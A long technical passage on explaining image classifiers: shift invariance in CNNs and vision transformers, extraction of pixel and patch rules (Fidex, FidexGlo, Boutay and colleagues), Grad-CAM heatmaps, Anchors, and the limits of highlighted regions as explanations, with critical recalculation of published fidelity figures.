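Trained networks have many overlapping filters and don't miss objects as crudely as the example does, but skipping positions still measurably affects them. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) measured this effect in VGG, a standard CNN, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Before the first pooling layer, the feature maps moved exactly with the image. After it, they did so only when the image shifted by a multiple of two pixels, and each further pooling layer doubled that number.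 After all five pooling layers, the shift had to be a multiple of 32 pixels, the full width of the image.

Training on shifted images made up for much of this loss. When Zhang trained the network without them, it gave two random shifts of the same image the same label 88.1% of the time. Adding shifted images to the training data raised this to 96.6%. Blurring the feature maps before skipping positions raised it further, to as much as 98.8%, because a blurred response spreads to neighbouring positions and is less likely to disappear.

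Azulay and Weiss moved ImageNet photographs by one pixel and reported that this could change a network's prediction up to 30% of the time. That figure is often a poor guide to ordinary photographs, because it comes from tests that placed a shrunken photograph on a larger background. For three networks from one software library, the prediction changed 18% to 20% of the time when the background was black, but 6% to 7% of the time when they cropped the photographs in the usual way. The networks were least sensitive to shifts in photographs that resembled their training images. Training on shifted images had therefore made them insensitive to the position of familiar-looking objects, but this didn't extend to every image.

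Small shifts change the labels of newer networks less often. Shifman and Weiss simulated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop within a larger photograph, which removed pixels at one edge and added new ones at the opposite edge. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that kept the same label. "Worst" means that they searched for the shift most likely to change the label.

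| Network | One pixel, random | One pixel, worst | Nine pixels, random | Nine pixels, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |

The first two networks are CNNs. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Position still matters, because moving the image changes how its contents are divided among the patches. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this change as a separate source of the same kind of error.

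Larger shifts matter more. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) moved ImageNet photographs by up to 50 pixels in each direction, which lowered a VGG network's accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. They then built a version that discards most information about position by averaging whole feature maps at several depths, and its accuracy fell by an average of 5 points.

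The modified network's accuracy was steadier, but both versions averaged about 64% across all the shifts. The published averages imply that the original network was right on about 73% of the unshifted photographs and the modified one on about 69%, so the modified network lost less accuracy partly because it started lower. The modification also did not protect against rotation, and all the versions became less accurate as the researchers turned the photographs by up to 20 degrees.

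In a simpler test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that the skipped positions had a clear effect on accuracy. With pooling windows of two pixels, accuracy peaked at shifts of two, four and six pixels and dipped in between. With windows of three or four pixels, it peaked at multiples of the window size.

Exact shift invariance is possible. On CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss trained a CNN that skipped no positions. It was perfectly invariant and about 80% accurate, but they thought the method required too much computation for larger images. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, still skipped positions but chose which to keep based on the feature map, so that the selection moves with the object. Their networks gave the same answer under every shift tested, even before training.

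That guarantee covers whole-pixel shifts in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) applied the same method to a vision transformer. Its prediction stayed the same for 100% of random whole-pixel shifts but only 94.0% of half-pixel shifts. The figures were 99.5% and 99.4% for their own design, and 91.4% and 89.8% for the unmodified transformer.

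Most networks that a researcher might want to explain lack these modifications, which limits the fidelity of any rule set that ignores position. Such a rule set gives a photograph and its shifted copy the same label, so if the network gives them different labels, the rules must disagree with it on at least one of the two. ResNet-50 changed its label for 5.5% of random one-pixel shifts, so these rules could match it on at most 97.25% of the originals and copies combined. At the 20% rate that Azulay and Weiss measured for shrunken photographs, the limit would be 90%. Rules could exceed these limits only by responding to the shift, either through the objects' positions or through the pixels that change at the edges.

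Conditions on a network's internal features can be less stable than its labels. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2's internal features to match each photograph to the most similar of 1,300 photographs in the same class. A random one-pixel shift changed the match about 15% of the time but the label only 2.4% of the time. ERIC's rules test whether filters are active, so a small movement of the object could change which rule applies even when the network's label stays the same.

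## How well have pixel rules extracted from convolutional networks worked?

Handwriting and photographs are more regular than the images used in the count of 729 rules, so only experiments can show how many rules a real CNN needs. In an early attempt, *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN* (Bologna and Fossati, 2020) extracted one set of rules for a network's dense layers and another for its convolutional layers.

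### Two sets of rules for one network

On the MNIST digits, their CNN applied two rounds of filters and pooling to each 28 by 28 image. This left 32 feature maps of 4 by 4, or 512 numbers, which the dense layers used to classify the digit.

The first stage extracts rules from the dense layers. Bologna and Fossati inserted a staircase function that slightly rounds each of the 512 numbers. With enough steps, the altered network behaves almost exactly like the original, so the function can be added to a trained CNN without retraining. A rule might be "if filter 3 responds above 0.5 in the top left and filter 8 responds below 0.2 in the centre, the digit is a 7". Its conditions still refer to fixed positions, but on a 4-by-4 grid.

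The second step translates each of these rules into conditions on pixels, using a new network that determines whether an image satisfies the rule. This network applies a staircase function to every pixel, followed by the original convolutional and pooling layers, a layer that checks each condition of the rule, and an output that activates only if all the conditions hold. Rules extracted from this network test single pixels.

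The other dataset had 3,297 colour photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. To save computing time, the researchers averaged blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which reduced each photograph to a grey picture of 28 by 28. The first step gave these results on test images:

| | Digits | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network with the staircase | 99.4% | 81.8% |
| Fidelity | 98.3% | 94.5% |
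| Rule accuracy | 97.8% | 80.3% |
| Rules | 1,570 | 222 |
| Antecedents per rule | 11.6 | 6.9 |

Decision trees trained directly on the pixels gave much less accurate rules, at 88.4% for the digits and 70.9% for the skin lesions.

All the figures in the table belong to the rules about filter responses. The paper's abstract attributes "high fidelity" to rules that locate pixels, but Bologna and Fossati report neither fidelity nor accuracy for the pixel rules. They used only the first set for prediction. They never say outright why, but the number of pixel rules and the time needed to extract them are the likely reasons. They show the second step for four of the digit rules:

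| Digit | Training images covered by the filter rule | Pixel rules needed to translate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,479 | 157 |
| 2 | 608 | 124 |
| 7 | 873 | 204 |
| 8 | 496 | 218 |

That is an average of 176 pixel rules per filter rule. At the same rate, all 1,570 filter rules would produce about 276,000 pixel rules, over five times the number of training images. The true total would probably be lower, because filter rules that cover fewer images should need fewer pixel rules. The extraction program ran only on ordinary processors, and the researchers considered the second step too slow for VGG, the larger CNN they also tried on the skin lesions.

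Many of the pixel rules were also narrow. One filter rule for malignant lesions covered 190 training images and was right on 87.5% of the 48 test images it covered. Converting it produced 67 pixel rules, and the first nine illustrated in the paper cover only three or four training images each. Such narrow rules may rarely apply to a new photograph.

### One staircase in front of the whole network

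The image experiments in *Fidex and FidexGlo* avoid the second translation by placing a single staircase layer directly after the input. The layer works like the one in the SVM model, with pixels in place of columns, and stays frozen during training. Fidex can then search the layer's thresholds as it does for a table.

An image of 64 by 64 pixels with 255 steps has 4,096 × 255 = 1,044,480 candidate thresholds. To make the search feasible, Fidex ignores a random share of the pixels and thresholds at each iteration, as in the Ionosphere experiment. It ignored 80% of each for digits, 90% for faces and 95% for cracks in buildings. At 95%, Fidex tries 5% of the thresholds on 5% of the pixels, or about 2,600 candidates per iteration.

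Which pixels appear in a rule therefore depends partly on chance. If a rule tests one pixel on a stroke of a digit, the pixel next to it might have worked equally well but been unavailable at that step.

*Fidex and FidexGlo* reports the test-image results in the table below, where each row is an average over ten trained networks. The face networks distinguished happy expressions from all others in 48-by-48-pixel pictures. The crack networks detected whether a photograph of a building showed a crack.

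| Images and network | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Rule accuracy | Rules | Antecedents per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small CNN | 99.43% | 96.43% | 96.09% | 6,082.1 | 5.5 |
| Digits, VGG | 99.47% | 96.40% | 96.10% | 6,063.6 | 5.6 |
| Faces, VGG | 90.81% | 93.06% | 86.21% | 6,765.1 | 4.4 |
| Cracks, VGG | 99.86% | 99.30% | 99.21% | 1,104.3 | 14.2 |

Unequal class sizes inflate only the face results. A rule that always answered "unhappy" would have been right on about 75% of the test faces. The network's accuracy was 15.5 percentage points higher than that, and the extracted rules' accuracy was 10.9 points higher. Half of the crack photographs showed a crack, and the digits had ten classes, so always giving the same answer would do badly on both.

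The rules made more mistakes than the networks in every row. On the 8,000 test photographs of buildings, the network made about 11 mistakes on average and the rules about 63. On digits, the rules made about seven times as many mistakes as the network. When the rules and networks disagreed on Ionosphere, the rules were usually right. For images, the published averages imply that the rules were right in about one in six disagreements on faces and almost none on digits and cracks.

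*Fidex and FidexGlo* attributes the large number of digit rules to the large number of training images, but that can't be the whole explanation. The face dataset needed six times as many rules as the crack dataset, although they had similar numbers of training images (28,709 and 32,000). Face images evidently have less in common, pixel by pixel, than crack images do. There was one rule for every four face images and one for every 29 crack images, compared with one for about every 43 patients in the Breast Cancer table.

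Extracting one set of rules in *Fidex and FidexGlo* took about thirteen hours on 128 processors in parallel, but the paper doesn't specify the dataset. When a referee asked for running times and memory use, the researchers replied in the published reviews that they had not recorded exact figures.

### Reading a digit rule

One of the rules for the digit 4 covers 565 training images and 103 test images, and it is right on all 103. The paper marks its conditions as coloured dots on the digit, green for a pixel that must be brighter than some threshold and red for one that must not be. MNIST digits are bright on a dark background, so green dots normally lie on the pen strokes. The conditions are:

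- three pixels on the strokes must be bright;
- two pixels in the gap between the two upright strokes, in the upper half, must be dark;
- two pixels to the left of the stem, in the lower half, must be dark;
- one pixel to the right of the stem must be dark.

A person can see why these conditions suit a 4. The dark pixels in the gap fit an open top, and those on either side of the stem fit a single stroke below. The rule also covers 4s with thick and thin strokes and with gaps of different widths.

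But "gap" and "stem" are a person's descriptions of the picture. The rule only compares the brightness of eight numbered pixels with eight thresholds. If the 4 moved far enough to the right, its stem would cover the pixel that has to be dark, and the rule would no longer apply.

### How much does alignment explain?

MNIST digits are centred and scaled to a similar size, which must account for much of the result. The rule for 4 covers roughly a tenth of the 4s in the test set, and the rules that the paper shows for 0 and 1 each cover about a fifth of theirs. A few fixed bright and dark pixels could hardly fit so many digits if the digits could appear anywhere in the frame.

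The face pictures are also roughly centred, but alignment helps less there because heads turn, mouths differ in shape, and the light falls differently on each face. The three rules that *Fidex and FidexGlo* illustrates for happy faces each cover about 30 of the 7,215 training images and six to eight of the 1,774 test images.

One of these rules shows that the same pixel can fall on different facial features in different pictures. On the average of the faces the rule covers, one condition falls on the teeth and another on an eyebrow. In one test picture that satisfies the rule, the head is turned slightly, and the first condition falls on the lower lip and the second on a dark part of the nose. The rule gives the same answer, but "the teeth are bright" would be a false description of why it applies. In another example, the face is turned but the conditions still fall on similar features, so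 some rules tolerate a small movement better than others.

Neither paper measures the effect of alignment directly. A simple way to do so would be to shift the test digits by a few pixels, without changing the rules, and check how often the rules and the network still agree. Fidelity would probably fall, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### Why do the rules work on cracks?

The crack rules have the highest fidelity of the three image datasets, and there are far fewer of them, even though cracks should be harder than MNIST's centred digits. A crack can run through any part of a photograph in any direction.

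Pixel rules can work for cracks partly because cracks are long. Assume that every crack is a dark line three pixels wide that runs from one edge of a 64 by 64 image to the opposite edge, on an otherwise bright wall. A crack from top to bottom must cross row 32, where it darkens at least three neighbouring pixels. Testing every third pixel in that row will therefore detect it, which takes 21 rules with one antecedent each. Another 21 rules for column 32 detect every crack that runs from left to right. These 42 rules recognise all such cracks, although the number of possible cracks is enormous. A small bright block, by contrast, can lie entirely outside any given row.

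Rules for "no crack" have to be longer. In this example, one must require all 42 pixels to be bright, because a crack could run through any of them. *Fidex and FidexGlo* also reports significantly more antecedents in the real rules for photographs without cracks, which must account for much of the average of 14.2. But Fidex could take at most 20 steps per rule, so no rule tested more than 20 of the 4,096 pixels. A photograph with a thin crack that missed all of them could satisfy a rule for "no crack".

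The paper illustrates two very similar crack rules. The larger one requires a dark pixel near the middle of the image and a bright pixel in the background. It covers 4,549 training photographs, more than a quarter of those with cracks, and 1,120 test photographs.

This share is surprisingly large. A three-pixel crack crossing the middle row at a random place would darken any given pixel only about 5% of the time. Unless the threshold is loose enough to include other dark areas, real cracks must be wider than that or pass through the middle more often than they would by chance. The photographs may be somewhat aligned after all.

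The researchers also averaged all the photographs that each rule covers. Both averages show a small dark spot near the centre of a bright surface. They conclude from this that VGG looks for a dark area in the central part of the image and a bright area elsewhere, and say many of the rules are of this kind.

But the rule would produce such a spot whatever the network's strategy was. Every photograph it covers has to be dark at the tested pixel, so their average is dark there too. The rest of each crack runs in a different direction from one photograph to the next, so it fades from the average, and even long cracks average to a spot. If straight cracks three pixels wide pass through the tested pixel at random angles, a point ten pixels away is dark in only about 10% of the photographs, and a point twenty pixels away in about 5%.

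VGG applies its filters at every position, so the network could be detecting dark lines anywhere in the image. The rules would still agree with it on these photographs, because a dark pixel in the middle of a bright wall usually belongs to a crack. A photograph of an uncracked wall with a round stain in the middle would help test whether the network is detecting lines. The rule would classify the stain as a crack, but a network that detects lines might not. *Fidex and FidexGlo* doesn't include such a test and leaves noisy and deliberately misleading images to future work.

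### The case for pixel rules

*Fidex and FidexGlo* defends pixel rules on the grounds that they can predict and not only describe. A map of the important pixels usually highlights the digit itself, whichever digit it is, so nobody could use it to tell a 3 from an 8. The rule for 4, however, gives an answer when applied to a new picture, and one can count how often that answer matches the network's. The researchers argue that a good explanation should be able to replace the model to some extent.

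The results partly support this. On digits, the rules matched the network's answer for more than 96% of the test images. But the rules can't fully replace the network, because FidexGlo still needs it to settle conflicts between rules and to explain images that no rule covers. The paper doesn't report coverage for the image rule sets, so it is unclear how many test images satisfied no rule.

Pixel rules can also be defended because they need no concepts defined in advance. For a method whose rules refer to "teeth" or "wheel", somebody first has to choose those concepts and teach them to a model. If the network relies on something that nobody thought of, these concept-based rules may miss it.

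Bologna and Fossati extracted a rule for benign skin lesions that tested pixels in the top left corner of the picture, where there was usually no lesion. They compared the brightness of those pixels in the two classes and found that the corner was dark more often in benign photographs, perhaps because of how the photographs were taken. A doctor listing concepts for skin cancer would be unlikely to include a dark top left corner. The corner is also in the same place in every photograph, so these pixels had a fixed meaning, like a column in a table.

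The same rules were much less informative about the lesions themselves. Malignant cases tended to have more of the "must be dark" conditions inside the dark area, but the researchers struggled to say what else distinguished the two classes. They hoped specialists might recognise something around the tested pixels.

Pixel rules therefore leave the choice of concepts to the reader. The averaged images help, because a smile is easier to recognise in an average of 30 faces than in five brightness thresholds. But with more than 6,000 rules, there are more than 6,000 averages to look at. The researchers acknowledge that examining thousands of rules takes a long time, and they told a referee that they did not know exactly how experts would use them. *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, uses small pieces of the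 image instead of single pixels.

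## How are rules presented as regions of attention in an image?

A single pixel can be bright or dark, but it takes a group of pixels to show a curve or a corner. A condition about a patch of 7 by 7 pixels can therefore carry more information than a condition about one pixel. A rule with such conditions usually appears as a picture with a few marked areas. Other kinds of explanation produce similar pictures, but their markings mean different things:

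| Kind of explanation | What an area is | What the marking means | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A cell in a coarse grid | The area raised the score for one class | One image |
| Local rule over segments | A segment of one image | Keeping this segment helps to keep the label | Altered versions of that image |
| Global rule over patches | A square at fixed coordinates | A probability for this square is above or below a threshold | Every image of the same size |

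### Heatmaps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a heatmap that works with many kinds of CNN. It shows which parts of an image raised the network's score for a chosen class. The calculation uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and has two steps:

α_k = (1 / Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

L(i, j) = max( 0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j) )

Here y is the network's score for the class, A_k(i, j) is the response of filter k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the feature map. The derivative ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j) measures how fast the score changes with that response. Averaging it over all positions gives each filter a single weight, α_k. The heatmap L is the sum of the weighted feature maps, with negative sums replaced by zero.

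Suppose the last layer has two filters, each with a 2 by 2 grid of responses. Filter 1 has responses of 3 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. Filter 2 has 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. If the filters' weights are 0.5 and −0.4, the weighted sums are 1.5 and −0.8 in the top row and 0 and 0.1 in the bottom row. The heatmap therefore highlights the top left. The top right lowered the score, but in the heatmap it looks the same as the bottom left, where neither filter responded.

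These heatmaps are coarse. In VGG, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each score covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues produced sharper pictures by combining the heatmap with an older technique that works pixel by pixel. In the human studies that *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016) describes, these pictures helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions.

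A heatmap handles a moving object better than a pixel rule does because the program calculates a new heatmap for each image. When the object moves, the responses in the feature maps roughly move with it, and so does the highlighted area. But a heatmap contains no condition that could be true or false of the next image, so it has no coverage, and its fidelity can't be measured the way a rule's can.

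### Local rules over segments

Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, produces a rule for a single prediction. For an image, a program first divides the picture into segments, each a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An anchor is a set of segments that is nearly enough on its own to hold the network to its answer. The condition is

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z keeps the segments in A ) ≥ τ,

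where x is the original picture, z is an altered version of it, f is the network's label, and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. Precision is thus the fidelity of one rule, measured on altered copies of one picture.

A photograph of a terrier might be divided into 20 segments, two of which show the head. The program keeps those two, replaces some or all of the other 18, and runs the network on the altered picture. If the network still classifies 980 of 1,000 such pictures as "terrier", the estimated precision is 98%. Because this estimate comes from a sample, the method looks for a set of segments whose true precision reaches the threshold with high probability. Among those sets, it chooses the one with the highest coverage, which favours small sets. If the program instead keeps each of the 20 segments with a probability of one half, a quarter of the altered pictures contain both head segments,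 but only an eighth also contain a particular body segment.

Whether a group of segments counts as an anchor depends on what replaces the rest of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues cover the other segments with parts of another photograph. One could also paint them grey, but the resulting pictures would be unlike any photograph in the network's training data. Suppose only a terrier's head is left visible, and the network classifies 99% of the pictures with grey filling as "terrier" but only 90% of those filled from other photographs, some of which show cats. With a threshold of 95%, the head would be an anchor only with the grey filling.

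Segments also have no fixed meaning across photographs. Segment 4 may be a dog's head in one photograph and part of a sofa in another. A rule such as "segments 4 and 5 are present" can therefore only apply to altered versions of the original photograph, so Anchors avoids the problem of position by not generalising across photographs.

### Who calls them regions of attention?

*Transferring CNN Features Maps to Ensembles of Explainable Neural Networks* (Bologna, 2023) uses the phrase "regions of attention" for rules extracted from a CNN. Bologna used photographs of skin lesions and a CNN with four rounds of filtering and pooling, with 32 filters in each round. He passed the feature maps to small DIMLP networks, 32 for each round, and extracted rules from these networks. The rules at the top level tested the probabilities of "malignant" and "benign". Bologna then drew the rules as squares on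 the photograph and called these squares regions of attention that determine the classification.

A square is the natural shape for a region because each value in a feature map depends on a square of pixels. Suppose a CNN applies 5 by 5 filters and then 2 by 2 pooling, and does both twice. The first filter covers 5 by 5 pixels, and pooling widens this to 6 by 6. The second round widens it to 14 by 14 and then 16 by 16. On a 28 by 28 image, the result is a grid of 4 by 4 values, each of which depends on its own square of 16 by 16 pixels. The condition "filter 3 responds above 0.5 in the top left" can then appear as a square in that corner. The square shows which pixels the filter's response depends on, although the condition tests only how strong that response is.

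On average, the method extracted about 142 rules, with 5.4 antecedents each and a fidelity of 95.5%. That fidelity appears in the results for the DIMLP ensemble, so it probably measures agreement with the ensemble rather than the CNN. The two models had almost the same average accuracy, but in one of the ten trials the CNN classified 85.3% of test images correctly and the ensemble 83.3%, so they must have disagreed on at least 2% of the images.

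Other researchers use the word "attention" differently. *CAPE* (2024) uses it for the relative importance of areas in heatmaps like Grad-CAM's. In a vision transformer, attention is a calculation that determines how much information each patch takes from the others. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, consider maps of attention values "partial and insufficient cues" to how the network decides. They built a modified transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from separate patches. Bologna's regions only mark the places that a rule's conditions refer to, so they need neither a heatmap nor a transformer.

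### How the patch method works

Boutay and colleagues also draw their rules as squares, but they cut the squares out of the image before any rule extraction takes place. For digits, the method has five steps:

1. A program cuts each 28 by 28 image into every possible patch of 7 by 7 pixels, moving one pixel at a time. This gives 22 × 22 = 484 overlapping patches.
2. A small network, the patch network, learns to predict the digit from a single patch and the coordinates of its top left corner.
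3. For each patch, the patch network gives a probability for each of the ten digits. That makes 484 × 10 = 4,840 numbers per image. The program adds the 784 original pixels, for a total of 5,624.
4. A combined network learns to classify the image from these 5,624 numbers. They first pass through a staircase layer with 100 steps. VGG then processes the pixels, a smaller CNN processes the patch probabilities, and a few dense layers merge the two.
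5. FidexGlo extracts rules from the combined network, with each of the 5,624 numbers as a column.

This turns the images back into a table. One column might hold the probability of a 9 for the patch whose corner is at row 5, column 12 of the image. That column means the same thing for every image, just as a "glucose" column does for every patient. But the patch stays in the same place wherever the digit is.

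The researchers also applied the method to CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and to FER2013, the face dataset from the earlier experiments with pixel rules. CIFAR-10 used the same steps and settings, with 676 patches per photograph. For faces, the patches measured 8 by 8 pixels, and the combined network consisted of a separate VGG for each of the two classes, "happy" and "not happy". When the researchers tried smaller patches on faces, the rules used single pixels and no patches.

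The patch network receives only a small part of the image, so it is often wrong. On test images, it predicted the right class for 51% of digit patches and 33% of CIFAR-10 patches, compared with about 10% for guessing. On faces it was right 75.29% of the time, but according to the counts in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, always answering "not happy" would do equally well. (Boutay and colleagues report that 66.6% of faces are not happy, which doesn't fit these counts.) The network's probabilities can still be useful, because a patch from a smiling mouth may raise the probability of "happy" from 20% to 45% without changing the answer.

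The combined network does much better. On all three datasets, its accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of an ordinary VGG trained on the images alone. But someone who already has a trained VGG would have to train two more networks to use the method, and the rules would explain the combined network rather than the original VGG.

### What the patch rules look like

A rule for the digit 9 has three patches around the loop where a 9 must be likely and one patch near the bottom where an 8 must be unlikely. Boutay and colleagues point out that an 8 could also satisfy the three conditions around the loop, so the rule needs the last condition to exclude it. Another rule for the same image has two patches where a 9 must be likely and one at the top right where a 4 must be unlikely.

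These rules contain information that a Grad-CAM heatmap omits. A heatmap for the class 9 shows only the areas that raised the score for a 9, while the rule also includes an area that must not look like part of an 8. The rule also has a threshold for each condition, so a program can check it on a new image.

One rule for the digit 0 has four conditions. A 0 must be likely in three patches, with a probability of at least 67.65% in one of them, and one pixel must be darker than 0.11. This rule covers 3,362 training images, more than half of the zeros, and had no errors on training or test images. The pixel rule for 0 from the earlier experiments covered only about a fifth of the zeros in the test set. A patch condition can cover more images because the patch network may give similar probabilities to thick and thin strokes.

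The rules for photographs are harder to follow. One rule for trucks includes a patch with a condition on the probability of a frog and another on the probability of a ship. Boutay and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that the brown, grey and blue on the front of the truck resemble the colours in frog pictures, and that the edge between the truck and its wheels resembles the edge between a ship and the water.

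That rule covers seven training images and one test image, which shows a truck. The rule classifies the truck correctly and the network does not. Boutay and colleagues count this in the rule's favour, but the rule fails as an explanation here because its answer differs from the network's.

### Results on digits, photographs and faces

The results on test images were:

| | Digits (MNIST) | Faces (FER2013) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
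|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the combined network | 99.61% | 92.46% | 92.65% |
| Fidelity | 99.05% | 91.49% | 76.55% |
| Rule accuracy | 98.82% | 86.21% | 72.79% |
| Rules | 1,825 | 7,277 | 22,233 |
| Antecedents per rule | 3.18 | 3.75 | 3.98 |
| Training images covered per rule | 473.05 | 23.38 | 6.22 |

Each figure comes from a single run because the method is slow. For CIFAR-10, training the two networks took about 31 hours, and extracting the rules took another 52 hours on 48 processors. The researchers expect little variation between runs, based on their earlier experiments. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 99% and 77%, but it could explain a difference of a point or two.

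On digits, patches worked much better than pixels. There were less than a third as many patch rules as pixel rules for VGG in *Fidex and FidexGlo*. The patch rules were also shorter, and their fidelity was 2.65 percentage points higher. Patches brought no such improvement on faces. The patch rules were slightly more numerous than the pixel rules, their fidelity was about 1.6 points lower, and their accuracy was the same. The two papers used different networks and settings, so the comparison is only approximate. But it suggests that a larger unit doesn't help by itself, and that the patch network also has to extract something useful from each patch.

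### What happens to images that no rule covers?

The published fidelity includes test images that satisfy no rule. Boutay and colleagues count the rule set as agreeing with the network by default in these cases, which made up 24.42% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

Removing them is simple. If F is the published fidelity and D the share of images without a rule, the fidelity on covered images is

(F − D) / (1 − D).

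For CIFAR-10, this is (76.55 − 24.42) / (100 − 24.42) = 52.13 / 75.58, or about 69.0%. The correction is smaller for faces and makes almost no difference for digits:

| | Digits | Faces | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published fidelity | 99.05% | 91.49% | 76.55% |
| Images without a rule | 2.13% | 16.01% | 24.42% |
| Fidelity on covered images | 99.0% | 89.9% | 69.0% |

The paper also gives an "explainability rate" of 69.12% for CIFAR-10. This is a different quantity from the 69.0% figure because it also includes images whose rules all agree with each other but not with the network.

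Even the corrected figures may be too favorable. If the patch experiments discarded rules that contradict the network, as FidexGlo did on tables, an image with one matching rule and three contradictory ones would count as a success.

Another pair of published figures avoids this problem. On average, a CIFAR-10 image satisfied 1.96 rules that matched the network and 0.94 that contradicted it. The paper describes these as averages over training images, but they must come from test images, because the researchers required every rule to match the network perfectly on the training images. About a third of the rules that applied to a test image therefore contradicted the network, compared with about 11% for faces and less than 1% for digits. According to HES-XPLAIN's manual, the program also displays contradictory rules to the user, who would see an average of almost one per CIFAR-10 image.

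Boutay and colleagues suggest that such "wrong" rules may sometimes predict the correct class, as with the truck. Judging by the published figures, this is rare. When the rule set and the network disagreed on a CIFAR-10 photograph, the rules were right about 4% of the time. On the photographs that at least one rule covered, the rules were right about 67% of the time and the network about 93%.

### Does position explain the difference?

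Boutay and colleagues attribute the large number of CIFAR-10 rules mainly to variation in the objects' position, size and orientation. They note that digits and faces are usually centred and similar in size. This explanation is plausible because a patch condition, like a pixel condition, refers to fixed coordinates.

Patches should tolerate very small movements somewhat better. Two patches whose corners are one pixel apart share 42 of their 49 pixels, so a stroke that moves by one pixel usually stays inside the patch. If the object moves by seven pixels, the patch contains an entirely different part of the image. The patch network also receives the coordinates along with the pixels, so it can give different probabilities to the same wheel in two places. A rule about a wheel in one patch may therefore have no equivalent for a wheel elsewhere in the image.

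But we can't tell from comparing the datasets how much of the difference is due to position. CIFAR-10 photographs have colours and varied backgrounds, and two birds can look much less alike than two handwritten 7s. The patch network was also less accurate on CIFAR-10 than on digits, so its probabilities gave FidexGlo less useful information. Any of these differences could increase the number of rules even if every object were centred.

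The faces offer some evidence that position isn't the whole explanation. They are roughly centred, like the digits, but the method needed one rule for every four training faces, compared with one for every 33 digits. The rate for faces is much closer to that for CIFAR-10, which needed about one rule for every two photographs.

The high fidelity on faces is also partly due to the unequal classes. A rule that always predicted "not happy" would match the network on roughly 75% of faces, leaving 25 percentage points to gain. On covered images, the extracted rules gained about 15 of those points, or around 60%. On CIFAR-10, a constant prediction would match the network on about 10% of images, and the extracted rules gained 59 of the remaining 90 points, or around 66%. This comparison is rough because the covered images may have a different mix of classes, but it gives little reason to think that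 the rules captured the network's behaviour better on faces than on photographs of objects in varying positions. The face experiment also used larger patches, fewer classes and a different combined network, any of which could have affected the result in either direction.

A direct test of the effect of position could place every MNIST digit on a black background of 40 by 40 pixels, in the centre for one version of the dataset and at a random place for the other, and run the whole method on both with the same settings. Only the digits' positions would differ, so a consistent difference in the number of rules or their fidelity would be due to position.

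## What can a highlighted region not explain?

A highlighted region marks a place in an image. If that place contains only one thing that could matter, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion, the region is enough to identify it. Usually the place contains several, and the region doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Where, but not what

Suppose a network identifies a photograph as a green metallic sweat bee, and a heatmap highlights the bee's head. The network might have responded to the head's colour, texture or shape, and the heatmap could look the same in all three cases. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about highlights in general. To find out which property mattered, one would have to change one property at a time, such as the head's colour, and run the network again. The heatmap shows which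 part of the picture to edit first.

The same region can also be highlighted for different classes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two attention maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither explains why a network would choose one class over the other. Rudin adds that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem.

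*Fidex and FidexGlo* gives a medical example, in which a heatmap highlights a mole whether the diagnosis is melanoma or not. Grad-CAM's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose filter 1 responds to ragged edges and has a weight of 0.5 for "malignant", while filter 2 responds to smooth edges and has a weight of 0.5 for "benign". On a ragged mole, filter 1 responds with 2 and filter 2 with 0, so the heatmap for "malignant" is 1 at the mole and 0 elsewhere. On a smooth mole in the same place, the two responses are swapped, so the heatmap for "benign" is identical even though the network used opposite evidence.

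One reply is to compare the heatmaps for both classes on the same picture. For the ragged mole, the heatmap for "benign" would be blank, so the pair would show which diagnosis the mole supported, but not that the edge was the reason. Rudin also concedes that these maps can reveal which parts of an image a classifier ignores. If the mole were blank in both heatmaps, a doctor would have good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

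The objection also partly applies to patch rules. A condition such as "a frog must be likely in this patch" doesn't specify what in the patch resembles a frog, so Boutay and colleagues could only guess that the truck's colours were responsible.

### Absence, alternatives and combinations

Mirhaji and colleagues write that an entomologist would explain the bee by saying it has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but doesn't have a fuzzy body or dense hair on those legs. A highlight on the hind legs could refer to either of two conditions, the presence of pollen or the absence of dense hair.

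FLUENT, a system by Mirhaji and colleagues, chooses the best-supported rule from a list that experts wrote. It highlights the features that are present, and for each absent feature it shows another photograph that has it. This is much clearer than a heatmap, but they state that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process, so the network might have recognised a bee by something that no expert listed.

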